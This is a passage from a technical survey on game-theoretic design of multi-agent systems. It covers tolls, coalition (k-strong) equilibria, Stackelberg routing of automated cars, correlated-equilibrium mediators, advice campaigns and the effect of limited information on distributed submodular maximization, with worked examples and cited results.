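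This limit counts equilibria in which agents randomise. In this example, every equilibrium in which nobody randomises is optimal without any tax. A planner with unlimited computing time who may treat identical agents differently can also avoid the limit by assigning each agent its own link.

### Who bears the tax

All the figures in the table exclude taxes from the system cost, on the assumption that a tax is a transfer worth as much to the recipient as it costs the payer. The exclusion is harmless when the agents are machines, which pay nothing.

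*How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) examines tolls from the point of view of drivers, who bear both the delay and the charge. In Pigou's example with two roads, the optimal toll on the narrow road is worth half an hour, exactly the time its drivers save. Everyone still bears the equivalent of an hour, so the drivers gain only if the revenue comes back to them in some form. In the four-driver example, delays and tolls together fall from 10 minutes to 8 at the new equilibrium, while the delay alone falls to 4.

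### Ordinary problems

Two methods with the same worst case can perform very differently on ordinary problems. Paccagnan and Gairing note that other algorithms may still do better on particular instances. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, makes the general point that P could differ from NP while existing solvers handle the problems people care about perfectly well. A planner with a few dozen agents may simply compute the optimum, and the relevant comparison for taxed agents is then a ratio of 1, not 2.

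The hard problems in the proof are also general congestion games, in which an agent's options can be any sets of resources. Paccagnan and Gairing's taxes work on networks too, where the options are routes between two points, but their paper leaves open whether the limit for fast algorithms holds there. A fast planner might therefore be able to guarantee less than twice the optimum on networks with linear delays.

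## Letting small groups decide together

Letting some agents move together can improve equilibria, as tolls and well-designed objectives do for agents that move one at a time. In the two-agent covering example, neither agent can raise the covered value alone, but the pair reaches the optimum by moving together.

Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems*, extend this idea to any number of agents. A joint action $a$ is a $k$-strong equilibrium if no group of up to $k$ agents can raise the system welfare by changing its actions together while everyone else stays put:

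$$W(a) \ge W(a'_\Gamma, a_{-\Gamma}) \quad \text{for every group } \Gamma \text{ of at most } k \text{ agents and all their actions } a'_\Gamma.$$

With $k = 1$, a $k$-strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of agents with a common goal. With $k = n$, the group deciding together can include every agent, so only the centralised optimum qualifies. Raising $k$ from 1 to $n$ therefore moves the system gradually from local to central decision-making. For three agents with ten actions each, a 2-strong equilibrium must be at least as good as 270 other joint actions, compared with 27 for a Nash equilibrium.

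Any $k$ agents may act together, so each agent belongs to many groups, which connects decisions in different parts of the system. Robots that can talk only to their neighbours can form fewer groups. They can get stuck at more joint choices, so their guarantee is no better than the one for $k$-strong equilibria, where $k$ is the size of their largest group.

If the agents have a common goal, a $k$-strong equilibrium exists for every $k$, because no group can improve on the optimum. Groups of up to $k$ agents also reach one if they keep revising their choices together, for the same reason that agents revising alone reach a Nash equilibrium.

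### Averaging over groups

The smoothness argument for single agents adds up one condition per agent. Its group version averages over all groups of the same size. Suppose that for every two joint actions $a$ and $a'$,

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{z}} \sum_{|\Gamma| = z} W(a'_\Gamma, a_{-\Gamma}) \ge \lambda_z W(a') - \mu_z W(a).$$

The left side is the average welfare after a random group of $z$ agents switches from $a$ to its part in $a'$. Let $a$ be a $k$-strong equilibrium, $a'$ the optimum and $z$ at most $k$. No group can gain, so the average is at most $W(a)$, and rearranging gives

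$$\frac{W(a)}{W(a^{\text{opt}})} \ge \frac{\lambda_z}{1 + \mu_z}.$$

Every group size up to $k$ gives a valid bound, and the tightest one applies. For costs, the inequalities are reversed and $\lambda_z/(1+\mu_z)$ bounds the cost from above. The sign in front of $\mu$ is the opposite of that in the single-agent version, which had $1 - \mu$ in the denominator. Here $\mu_z$ is usually negative, because most agents keep their current actions and the average remains close to $W(a)$.

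For covering problems, one can find $\lambda_z$ and $\mu_z$ by asking how likely each resource is to be covered after a random group has switched:

- If agents cover a resource only in the optimum, at least one of those agents is in the group with probability at least $z/n$.
- If they cover it only at the equilibrium, it stays covered with probability at least $1 - z/n$.
- If they cover it in both, the worst case is that one agent covers it now and a different one would do so in the optimum. The resource loses its cover if the group contains the first agent but not the second, which has probability $h_z = \frac{z(n-z)}{n(n-1)}$.

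The average welfare is therefore at least $\frac{z}{n} W(a^{\text{opt}}) + \left(1 - \frac{z}{n} - h_z\right) W(a)$. With $z = k$, this guarantees a share of the optimum of

$$\frac{k/n}{k/n + h_k} = \frac{n-1}{2n-k-1}.$$

Filmus and Ward (2012), in *The Power of Local Search*, had already found this ratio for a central algorithm that starts from a solution and repeatedly exchanges up to $k$ choices at a time. Agents moving in groups take the same steps.

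Their example showing that the ratio cannot be improved extends the two-agent problem. Suppose there are five agents and pairs may move together. Agent 5 can cover either four resources or three others, all worth 1 each. Each of agents 1 to 4 can cover a different one of the first four resources, or a nearly worthless one. At the equilibrium, agent 5 covers the four and the others have nothing useful to cover, so the welfare is about 4. The optimum is 7. If agent 5 and one other agent moved together, they would give up four resources to cover three plus one, so they stay. A group of three would move, because it would then cover five.

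### How fast the guarantee rises

For any fixed group size $k$, the covering guarantee falls towards one half as the number of agents grows. With groups of five, the guarantee is 0.559 for 20 agents but only 0.510 for 100. It depends on the share of all agents that can decide together.

Ferguson and colleagues make an exact calculation practical for other kinds of welfare by adding up the equilibrium conditions for all groups of the same size. An equilibrium has to satisfy one condition for every group and every set of actions, which makes 21,699 conditions with 20 agents, two actions each and groups of up to five. Adding them up leaves five conditions, one for each group size.

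As in the programme for distribution rules, they label each resource by three counts: $s$ agents use it only at the equilibrium, $x$ in both joint actions and $t$ only in the optimum. If $\psi$ of the $s$ agents and $\omega$ of the $t$ agents belong to the group that switches, the resource ends up with $s + x + \omega - \psi$ users. The number of groups of size $z$ for which this happens is

$$\binom{s}{\psi}\binom{t}{\omega}\binom{n-s-t}{z-\psi-\omega}.$$

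The identities of the agents no longer matter. With $\theta$ and $w$ as in the programme for distribution rules, the equilibrium condition for groups of size $z$ becomes

$$\sum_{s,x,t} \theta(s,x,t) \left[\binom{n}{z} w(s+x) - \sum_{\psi,\omega} \binom{s}{\psi}\binom{t}{\omega}\binom{n-s-t}{z-\psi-\omega}\, w(s+x+\omega-\psi)\right] \ge 0.$$

The linear programme has $k$ of these conditions instead of one and is otherwise the same. The number of unknowns grows with the cube of the number of agents and is 1,770 for 20 agents.

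Ferguson and colleagues extend the ring construction from single agents to groups to show that adding up the conditions does not make the result too pessimistic. They use one ring for every possible order of the agents, which puts all groups of the same size in the same position. The worst case is exact, but it is far from any real system because 20 agents require about $5 \times 10^{19}$ resources for each label.

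For congestion games, Ferguson and colleagues use one set of programmes for an upper limit and another for a lower one. The two coincide in all the classes of costs that they computed. With linear costs, one can also solve the problem by hand. Let

$$\sigma = \frac{k-1}{n-1},$$

which is the probability that a random group of $k$ agents containing one particular agent also contains another particular agent. Averaged over groups of $k$, the equilibrium condition is a mixture. With weight $1-\sigma$ it is the condition for single altruistic agents, which limits the cost to 3 times the optimum. With weight $\sigma$ it is the condition that the equilibrium costs no more than the optimum. The price of anarchy is therefore

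$$3(1-\sigma) + \sigma = 3 - \frac{2(k-1)}{n-1}.$$

In the example with three altruistic agents stuck at a cost of 27, any two can switch to their short options together and reduce the cost to 21. The third then switches alone, which lowers the cost to the optimum of 9.

The table gives the guarantees for 20 agents with a common goal, found by solving the programmes. Values in the covering column are shares of the optimal welfare, and those in the other columns are multiples of the optimal cost.

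| Largest group | Covering | Linear costs | Quadratic costs | Fourth-power costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 3 | 13 | 391 |
| 2 | 0.514 | 2.89 | 12.05 | 329 |
| 4 | 0.543 | 2.68 | 10.26 | 209 |
| 5 | 0.559 | 2.58 | 9.42 | 153 |
| 6 | 0.576 | 2.47 | 8.61 | 118 |
| 10 | 0.655 | 2.05 | 5.08 | 56 |
| 15 | 0.792 | 1.53 | 2.66 | 12 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single selfish agents | – | 2.5 | 9.58 | 267.64 |

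In the worst case, agents who pursue a common goal but decide alone do worse than selfish agents, so altruistic groups must reach a certain size before they outperform selfish agents. Among 20 agents, that size is six with linear costs, five with quadratic costs and four with fourth-power costs. With linear costs, the threshold is about a quarter of the agents, however many there are. Matching the best local toll takes groups of ten or eleven out of 20.

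The gains are also spread unevenly across group sizes. With fourth-power costs, pairs remove 62 of the 390 units by which the worst case exceeds the optimum. On covering problems, pairs gain little, and half of the total improvement comes only after groups reach 14 of the 20 agents.

Groups help less where single agents already do well. If vehicles acquire their targets with probability $p$, leaving a target without its vehicle costs less than in a covering problem, and the guarantee is at most

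$$\frac{1}{1 + p\,\frac{n-k}{n-1}}.$$

With 20 vehicles and $p = 0.5$, it rises from 0.667 for single vehicles to at most 0.68 for pairs and 0.79 for groups of ten.

In some problems, coordination brings no benefit until everyone takes part. Suppose 20 players with a common goal are stuck on a connection that costs 1,000 when another costs 1. If any 19 of them switch together, the last player still needs the old connection and the total rises to 1,001. Only all 20 switching together can escape, so the price of anarchy is unbounded for every group size $k$ below 20. Partial coordination helps gradually when each agent's move has some value of its own, but it may achieve nothing when the benefit depends on the last agent to move.

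### How long groups take

Ferguson and colleagues describe two procedures. In the round-robin version, the groups take turns in a fixed order. Each group tries all its joint options while the other agents' actions stay fixed, and picks the best. The procedure stops when a whole round passes without a change, and it reaches a $k$-strong equilibrium after finitely many rounds. In the asynchronous version, a random group revises at each step, and the procedure reaches a $k$-strong equilibrium with probability 1.

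The number of comparisons in a round grows quickly with the size of the groups that may move together. With 20 agents and two actions each, a round takes 20 comparisons if agents move alone, 210 if pairs may also move, 21,699 for groups of up to five and 616,665 for groups of up to ten. A central computer could compare the current joint action with every alternative in 1,048,575 comparisons.

The number of rounds can also be very large. In their work on common-interest games, Ferguson and colleagues put the worst case for the round-robin procedure, with $m$ actions per agent, on the order of

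$$m^n \left(\frac{1}{1 - 1/m}\right)^k$$

welfare evaluations. There are only $m^n$ joint actions, so in the worst case the procedure does not save any computation over trying them all, and this is true at every $k$. What it does save is the need for one controller that can set every agent's action. Filmus and Ward likewise constructed covering problems in which even single exchanges need exponentially many steps to reach an exact local optimum.

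Their remedy is to accept a change only if it improves welfare by some minimum percentage. Suppose 20 agents start with one greedy pass, which guarantees at least half of the optimal welfare, and pairs then change their choices only if this raises welfare by at least 0.1 percent. Welfare can at most double after the greedy pass, so there can be at most 693 changes. The guarantee for pairs falls only from 0.514 to 0.511 of the optimum.

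Agents also collect welfare before they settle, and the group inequality limits how badly they can do in the meantime. Suppose a random group of exactly $k$ agents chooses its best joint action in each turn. Its choice is at least as good as switching to its part in the optimum. On covering problems, the expected welfare after $\tau$ turns is therefore at least

$$\frac{n-1}{2n-k-1}\left(1 - q^\tau\right) W(a^{\text{opt}}), \qquad q = 1 - \frac{k(2n-k-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

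whatever the starting point.

The shortfall shrinks by the factor $q$ in each turn. Among 20 agents, single agents need 22 turns before this bound reaches 90 percent of their final guarantee, pairs need 11, groups of five need 4 and groups of ten need 2. If each agent has two actions, single agents and pairs both evaluate 44 joint actions in total, groups of five evaluate 128, and groups of ten evaluate 2,048. Pairs therefore need about as much computation as single agents and have a slightly better guarantee, while large groups mostly save turns but need much more computation in each. Average welfare becomes good quickly even when the agents are slow to reach an exact equilibrium.

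### Redesigning what groups maximise

Agents that decide alone with a well-designed objective guarantee an efficiency of 0.632 on covering problems. Groups that maximise the system welfare must include nine of 20 agents to match this, or about 42 percent of the agents in large systems. On this measure, changing the objective achieves as much as extensive communication between agents.

Filmus and Ward explain that the redesign works because a resource with two agents stays covered when one of them leaves. Their algorithm therefore maximises a modified total that counts a resource at its full value when one agent covers it, 1.418 times that value when two do and 1.672 times when three do. The increments of 1, 0.418 and 0.254 match those in Gairing's rule, so an agent that maximises this total behaves as it would under that rule.

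Groups can also maximise a modified total instead of the system welfare. Every $k$-strong equilibrium is also an equilibrium for single agents, so with Filmus and Ward's total the guarantee is at least 0.632 for every $k$. When pairs among 20 agents maximise the system welfare, the guarantee is only 0.514.

Larger groups should probably maximise something different, however. Suppose again that B can either join A on r1, worth 1, or take r2, worth 0.4. If A and B decide together using the modified total, they both choose r1, because that gives 1.418, while splitting up gives 1.4. Full coordination therefore misses the optimum, which it would find by maximising plain welfare.

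Ferguson and colleagues therefore give each group size its own objective, and use a second linear programme to compute an upper limit on what any such design can guarantee. For 20 agents, the limit rises from about 0.632 for $k = 1$ to 1 for $k = 20$, where the plain welfare is the best objective. They conjectured that a single objective for all group sizes can reach the limit, but did not prove it.

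Separate objectives can also keep agents from settling. In the same example, if single agents use the modified total and pairs use the plain welfare, B alone moves from r2 to r1, because 0.418 exceeds 0.4. The pair then moves B back to r2, which raises the welfare from 1 to 1.4, and the cycle repeats. The proof that agents settle requires all groups, including single agents, to raise the same quantity.

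### Groups whose members have their own interests

The idea of stability against groups is older and comes from games in which each agent has its own payoff. In 1959, Robert Aumann defined a strong equilibrium as a joint action from which no group can move so that all its members gain. When agents' interests differ, such an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose each of two agents can give up 2 units of payoff so that the other gains 3. If neither does so, both gain by agreeing to do it, but any agent that does so gains by stopping. No joint action is therefore stable against both single agents and the pair.

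Where strong equilibria exist, they can be far better than ordinary ones. *Strong Price of Anarchy* (Andelman, Feldman and Mansour, 2009) studies jobs that choose machines. Suppose job 1 takes one minute on machine 1 and 100 on machine 2, and job 2 the reverse. If each is on its slow machine, both finish after 100 minutes. A job that switched alone would share a machine with the other and finish after 101, so neither moves. Deciding together, they would swap and both finish after one minute. Longer times on the slow machines can make this ratio as large as one likes, so the ordinary price of anarchy has no limit. The paper proves that strong equilibria always exist in these games and that their price of anarchy has a limit, which depends on the number of machines and the size of the groups.

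Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2014) developed a smoothness argument for such groups in *Strong Price of Anarchy, Utility Games and Coalitional Dynamics*. The argument covers games that meet the conditions of Vetta's valid utility games, except that the welfare need not have diminishing returns. At a strong equilibrium, at least one agent would not gain if all the agents moved to the optimum. Labelling this agent $n$ and repeating the argument with the rest puts the agents in an order such that agent $i$ would not gain if agents 1 to $i$ moved to the optimum and the others stayed.

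Agent $i$'s payoff is then at least what it adds in that mixed situation. When we sum these bounds over all agents, the intermediate terms cancel, so the payoffs total at least $W(a^{\text{opt}}) - W(a)$. They also total at most $W(a)$, so $W(a)$ is at least half of $W(a^{\text{opt}})$. Agents that decide alone can do much worse when returns do not diminish.

The guarantee requires groups of every size, and allowing only smaller groups may not help. *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (2025) gives an example with $T$ time steps. If $T$ is above 2 and groups have at most $T-2$ members, doing nothing is an equilibrium even though the optimum has positive welfare, so the price of anarchy is infinite. With groups of up to $T-1$ members and rising prices, the price of anarchy is at most $T$.

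Conflicting interests can also make the optimum unstable, which cannot happen under a common goal. In a Max-$k$-Cut game, each node of a network picks one of several colours and tries to differ from as many neighbours as possible, like a transmitter avoiding its neighbours' channels. With two colours, no group can deviate from an optimal colouring in a way that benefits all its members. This was conjectured to hold for more colours when all links count equally, and earlier work had confirmed it for groups of up to seven. *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* (2026) disproves the conjecture by showing that, for every number of colours from three upwards, some network has an optimal colouring that a group would abandon at the expense of the nodes outside it.

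If no joint action is stable against groups, a designer could look for the one that gives groups the least incentive to deviate. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) lets a mediator draw joint actions at random and measures a group's incentive by the gain of the member that gains least. Finding the probability distribution that minimises the largest incentive is NP-hard, even approximately, in games with relatively few joint actions and only one group that could deviate.

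## Central control of some agents, and recommendations to all

A central authority can close part of the efficiency gap without controlling every agent. It can command some agents and let the others respond, or it can only give each agent private advice.

### Controlling a share of the traffic

In Pigou's example, selfish drivers all take the narrow road. Suppose a controller commands a share $b$ of the drivers and sends them down the wide road, which always takes an hour. The others stay on the narrow road, which now takes $1-b$ hours, so the average travel time is

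$$b + (1-b)^2.$$

If the controller directs a quarter of the drivers, it cuts the average travel time from 1 hour to 0.8125, three quarters of the way to the optimum of 0.75. If it directs half of them, it reaches the optimum. A controller directing more than half would still send only half of all drivers down the wide road.

This arrangement is called Stackelberg routing, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm commits before the others. The controller routes its drivers first, knowing that the rest will respond selfishly. On parallel roads, it can compute the optimal routing for all the traffic, then assign its drivers to the roads that are slowest under that routing, filling each to its optimal load before moving to the next slowest. It starts with the slow roads because selfish drivers avoid them and fill the fast ones without being directed.

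In *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010) report Roughgarden's guarantees for this strategy. On parallel roads, the total travel time is at most $1/b$ times the optimum for delays of any shape, and at most $4/(3+b)$ times for linear delays.

To prove the first guarantee, let $T$ be the optimal travel time on the road where the controller runs out of cars. The uncontrolled drivers never take longer than $T$. If they did, every road that the controller had not filled would carry more traffic than in the optimum, which is impossible with the same number of drivers. In the optimum, at least a share $b$ of the drivers takes $T$ or longer. The average travel time is therefore at most $T$ in the controlled outcome and at least $bT$ in the optimum, apart from the extra time on roads slower than $T$. That extra time is the same in both, so it only brings the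 ratio closer to 1.

Both guarantees are tight. For linear delays, suppose the wide road takes 45 minutes instead of an hour and the controller has a quarter of the drivers. Without control, a quarter of the drivers would take the wide road and everyone would travel for 45 minutes. If the controller sends its quarter there, the rest take the narrow road and everyone still travels for 45 minutes. The optimum averages about 37 minutes, so the ratio is 1.231, which equals $4/(3+b)$ for $b = 1/4$.

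Suppose the delay on the narrow road rises more steeply. The wide road again takes an hour, but the narrow road takes almost no time until nearly three quarters of the drivers use it, and an hour at three quarters. If a controller has exactly a quarter of the cars and sends them down the wide road, the other drivers all take the narrow road and everyone travels for an hour. In the optimum, slightly more than a quarter of the cars take the wide road, and the average travel time is about 15 minutes. A controller with slightly more cars would reach it.

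A simpler strategy, called Scale, sends the same share $b$ of the optimal traffic down every route. In Pigou's example, Scale needs half of the drivers to get the average down to 0.8125, which the other strategy achieves with a quarter. But it also works on networks of any shape. For linear delays, Bonifaci and colleagues' bound is

$$\frac{\left(1+\sqrt{1-b}\right)^2}{1+2\sqrt{1-b}}.$$

Finding the best strategy is NP-hard even on parallel roads with linear delays. The Scale strategy comes within 12 percent of the best one on any network with such delays. The table gives total travel times as multiples of the optimum.

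| Share controlled | Pigou's roads | Parallel roads, linear delays | Parallel roads, any delays | Any network, linear delays (Scale) | Any network, any delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | No limit | 1.333 | No limit |
| 1/4 | 1.083 | 1.231 | 4 | 1.275 | No limit |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.143 | 2 | 1.207 | No limit |
| 3/4 | 1 | 1.067 | 1.333 | 1.125 | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

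The last column shows Bonifaci and colleagues' main result. They constructed networks in which the ratio grows with network size under every strategy, for any controlled share below 100%.

In a simplified example, a motorway has 100 sections, and 10,000 drivers travel its whole length. Each section passes a village with 1,000 drivers, who can use either that section or a side road that takes an hour. A section takes no time when only the through traffic uses it, but an hour as soon as a few villagers join. Villagers join until the section is as slow as the side road, so they save no time, but each through driver loses an hour on every section.

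A controller that directs half of the 110,000 drivers can keep the villagers of only 55 villages off the motorway. The through drivers still lose 45 hours each, and the total is 550,000 hours, compared with 100,000 in the optimum. With 10,000 villages and 100,000 through drivers, the ratio of the total to the optimum rises from 5.5 to about 50.

Two results are more favourable. On networks with one origin and one destination, built by joining roads end to end or side by side, the ratio is at most $1 + 1/b$. On any network, Bonifaci and colleagues give a strategy whose total travel time is at most that of an optimal routing of $1+\sqrt{1-b}$ times as much traffic. This factor is about 1.71 when half of the drivers are controlled and 2 when none are, which matches Roughgarden and Tardos's result for selfish drivers.

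Bonifaci and colleagues also mention a contrasting result on altruism by Chen and Kempe. If every driver puts at least some fixed weight on the average delay, the ratio has an upper limit on any network with fairly general delays. There is no such limit if some drivers are entirely selfish, however altruistic the others are.

### Roads shared by human-driven and automated cars

Automated cars could make this kind of control practical, because an operator can set their routes. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) extends Scale to automated cars that share roads with human drivers, and proves that the extended strategy lowers the price of anarchy on networks of any shape when delays are linear.

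Each automated car could choose the route that minimises everyone's total travel time, instead of following a controller. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, worked out when such cars help. If a trip consists of stages with a choice of parallel roads at each, they never do harm. If all routes take equally long when empty, and delays on all roads grow with the same power of traffic, they make no difference, because they rank the routes in the same order as ordinary cars do.

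On other networks, a few altruistic cars can increase total travel time. In one of Yi and Wei's examples, a version of Braess's network, human drivers take about 13.9 time units, and an unused direct road takes 18.3. An automated car that moves to the direct road lengthens its own trip by 4.41. It would shorten the other cars' trips by at least 4.89 in total if they all kept their routes, but the human drivers change routes in response, which reduces the saving to 4.38. Total travel time therefore rises until about 5 percent of the cars are automated, and then falls. The rise is below 0.1 percent, whereas a fully automated fleet would save almost 7 percent.

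For convex delays, Yi and Wei proved that one controller routing all the automated cars would reach the same equilibrium as cars that decide separately. Their controller takes the human drivers' current routes as given. A Stackelberg controller, which anticipates how the human drivers will react, can avoid doing worse than selfish routing, since it could always give its cars the routes they would have chosen selfishly.

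A fleet's operator may not want to minimise everyone's travel time. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) classifies fleets by the weights they give their own travel time and that of human drivers. A selfish fleet counts only its own time, a social fleet counts both, and a disruptive fleet tries to be fast while slowing human drivers down.

In Pigou's example, even a selfish fleet with half of the traffic lowers the average travel time to 0.8125 hours. Its cars delay one another on the narrow road, so its total time is lowest if it sends half of them down the wide road. A disruptive fleet of the same size would put all its cars on the narrow road, and the average would stay at one hour.

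The benefits can be uneven. When a controller achieves the optimum on Pigou's roads, its own cars take an hour and the others 30 minutes. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (2025) proposes rotating routes among automated cars that comply. If drivers on Pigou's roads alternated, each would average 45 minutes, but every second day each would have to take the slower road when a faster one was available. In the simulations of *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), human drivers between some origins and destinations had longer trips under every fleet objective, while others had the same or shorter ones.

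### Private recommendations

A mediator has less power than a controller, because agents follow its advice only if they want to. It can still improve on what they would do alone. In the game of Chicken, two drivers drive toward each other, and each can yield or dare. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, both get 0.

The total payoff is highest, at 12, when both yield, but then either would gain by daring. In the two equilibria without randomness, one dares and the other yields, for a total of 9. In a third equilibrium, each yields with probability 2/3, for an expected total of 9.33.

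Suppose a mediator draws "both yield" with probability 1/2, and each of the two outcomes in which one driver dares with probability 1/4. It tells each driver only that driver's own part. A driver told to dare knows that the other will yield, and so gets 7 by daring or 6 by yielding. A driver told to yield knows that the other will yield with probability 2/3, and expects 14/3 from either choice. Neither driver gains by disobeying if the other obeys, so this is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The drivers' expected payoffs add up to 10.5.

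The mediator cannot do better. If it drew "both yield" more often, a driver told to yield would think the other likely enough to yield that daring was the better choice. The recommendations must also be private, because a driver who learned that both had been told to yield would dare.

*On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) separates the gain from advice from the further gain from enforcement. The mediation value is the best correlated equilibrium divided by the best Nash equilibrium, here 10.5/9.33 or 1.125. The enforcement value is the optimum divided by the best correlated equilibrium, here 12/10.5 or about 1.14. The mediation value is at most 4/3 for two players with two actions each, but it has no limit once there is a third player or a third action. The enforcement value has no limit even in the smallest games.

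Advice does not help when each agent has one action that is best whatever the others do. A mediator on Pigou's roads could advise half of the drivers to take the wide road, but each of them would save time by ignoring the advice. Only a controller or a toll can keep them on the wide road.

Recommendations can improve the best outcome but not the worst. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so allowing correlated advice can add good and bad outcomes but removes none. In Chicken, a badly chosen mediator could have both drivers dare with probability 0.2 and exactly one dare the rest of the time. Neither driver would gain by disobeying, yet their total payoff would be 7.2, lower than in any Nash equilibrium.

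For some classes of games, such as linear congestion games, the added outcomes do not weaken the guarantee, because the worst Nash equilibrium in the class is already as bad as any of them. Bilò (2014), in *On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy*, proved that the same is true for a broader family of congestion games, including some in which a resource's cost falls as more agents use it, and for several other measures of system cost.

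Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found that the worst case for the best correlated equilibrium of a linear congestion game lies between 1.577 and 1.6, the same range as for the best Nash equilibrium. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013) concludes that advice can improve such games by a factor of at most 1.015. That doesn't follow, because advice may be useless in the worst games and still help in others.

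A mediator also needs information about what the agents want, and agents might lie to get better advice. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) constructs a mediator for large congestion games, which players are free to ignore. The mediator limits how much any one player's report can change the advice given to the others, so players gain little by lying. It is then approximately an equilibrium for players to use the mediator, report truthfully and follow its advice.

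### When only some agents follow the advice

Even if each agent does best to follow the advice when all others do, some agents will ignore it. *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, by Balcan, Blum and Mansour, studies campaigns that try to move agents from a bad equilibrium to a good one. Each player follows the advice with probability $\alpha$, and the others settle into an equilibrium among themselves, possibly the worst one available. Then the campaign ends, and all players, including the followers, keep switching to whatever is best for them until no one can gain by switching.

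The outcome depends on the game. In network games where players share the cost of connections, a few players who follow the advice can be enough to bring the others along. Suppose 100 players share a connection that costs 100, so each pays 1, while another costs 1 in total. If one player moves to the cheaper connection, anyone who joins pays at most half, so all the others follow. If each player follows the advice with 5 percent probability, the chance that at least one does is 99.4 percent. For these games, Balcan and colleagues proved that if each of $n$ players follows the advice with probability $\alpha$, the expected final cost is at most on the order of $(\log n)/\alpha$ times the optimum, compared with up to $n$ times without the advice.

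Other games have a threshold at one half. In one such game, each player picks red or blue and wants to match as many neighbours as possible. There are two groups of 100 players, one all red and one all blue, and each player is linked to everyone in their own group and a few players in the other. A campaign advises everyone to pick red. If 40 percent of the blue group follow, the rest still see mostly blue neighbours and stay blue, and the followers return to blue when the campaign ends. If 60 percent follow, red becomes the majority and the rest switch too.

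Balcan and colleagues proved that this threshold holds when every player has many neighbours. In networks of small separate clusters, a campaign that reaches a random 90 percent of the players still misses some clusters entirely.

In job scheduling, advice can fail even if all but two players follow it. Suppose many pairs of jobs are stuck on their slow machines, like the two jobs in the previous section. If one pair ignores the advice, neither of its jobs gains by moving alone, so both stay. The last job then finishes after 100 minutes instead of 1, however many other pairs moved.

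An authority that can choose whom to persuade relies less on chance. In the colour game, it only needs to persuade a group that contains most of the neighbours of every player outside it. Balcan and colleagues showed that if every player has an odd number of neighbours, there is always such a group with at most half of the players. To find one, they take an equilibrium of the opposite game, in which players try to differ from their neighbours, and choose the smaller colour group. At that equilibrium, every player outside the group has most of its neighbours inside it.

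## How much information from neighbours is enough

Agents that share a submodular welfare function can achieve at least half of the optimal welfare by choosing once each, in a fixed order. This guarantee assumes that every agent sees all the choices made before its own. An agent that sees only some of them may duplicate another agent's work.

Gharesifard and Smith (2017), in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information*, represent who sees whom as an information graph. A link from agent $j$ to a later agent $i$ means that $i$ knows what $j$ chose. Each agent picks the action that adds the most value to the choices it can see.

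With no links, each agent picks the action that is worth most on its own. The system then gets at least the value of the best single action. No agent's part in the optimum is worth more than that, so $n$ agents achieve at least $1/n$ of the optimum. They may achieve hardly more, for example if ten agents all pick the same resource worth 1 when each could have picked a private one worth 0.99.

### Four agents with missing links

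*The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Grimsman, Ali and colleagues, 2018) gives a covering example with four agents and five resources. Agents 1 and 2 see no other agents, agent 3 sees both of them, and agent 4 sees only agent 1. The values in this table reproduce the paper's totals.

| Agent | Options and values | Choice with missing links | Choice seeing all earlier agents | Optimum |
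|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 (2) or r3 (3) | r3 | r3 | r1 |
| 2 | r2 (1) or r3 (3) | r3 | r2 | r3 |
| 3 | r4 (3) or r5 (1) | r4 | r4 | r4 |
| 4 | r4 (3) or r5 (1) | r4 | r5 | r5 |
| Total covered value | | 6 | 8 | 9 |

Agent 2 doesn't know that agent 1 has taken r3, and agent 4 doesn't know that agent 3 has taken r4. Agent 4's link to agent 1 doesn't help, because the two have no options in common. Adding a link from agent 1 to agent 2, or from agent 3 to agent 4, would raise the total to 7, and adding both would raise it to 8.

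### Independent sets and cliques

The worst-case guarantee for a given graph depends on the size $\alpha$ of its largest independent set, the largest group of agents in which no agent sees any other. If each of these agents can take either a shared resource worth 1 or a private one worth slightly less, they all take the shared one, and the system gets about $1/\alpha$ of the optimum.

The result can be slightly worse if another agent sees one of these agents. If this other agent can choose only the shared resource or a worthless one, it finds the shared resource taken and adds nothing. In the optimum, it would cover the shared resource and the others would cover their private ones, so the system gets only $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the optimal value. Grimsman and colleagues show that this limit applies to every graph with more than one largest independent set. In the four-agent graph, agents 1 and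 2 form a largest independent set and agent 3 sees both, so the guarantee cannot exceed one third.

A lower limit comes from cliques, which are groups in which every agent sees all earlier members. Let $X$ be the agents' choices, $O$ the optimal ones, and $N_i$ the choices that agent $i$ sees. Write $V(x \mid S)$ for what $x$ adds to the welfare of $S$. The steps behind the one-half guarantee, with $N_i$ in place of all the earlier choices, give

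$$V(O) \le V(X) + \sum_i V(o_i \mid N_i) \le V(X) + \sum_i V(x_i \mid N_i).$$

Suppose the agents are divided into $k$ cliques. Each agent sees at least the earlier members of its own clique, so the last sum, taken over one clique, is at most the value of that clique's choices, which is at most $V(X)$. The optimum is therefore at most $(1+k)\,V(X)$, and the guarantee is at least $1/(1+k)$.

The four agents divide into two cliques, agents 1 and 4 and agents 2 and 3, so their guarantee is exactly one third. The example in the table achieves 6 out of 9, which is twice the guarantee.

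The two limits are not always equal. In a ring of five agents, each linked to two others, the largest independent set has two agents, but it takes three cliques to cover all five. Grimsman and colleagues tighten the lower limit by giving cliques fractional weights. Each agent belongs to two linked pairs, so counting all five pairs at half weight covers every agent exactly once. The total weight is 2.5, so the guarantee lies between $1/3.5$, or about 0.286, and one third.

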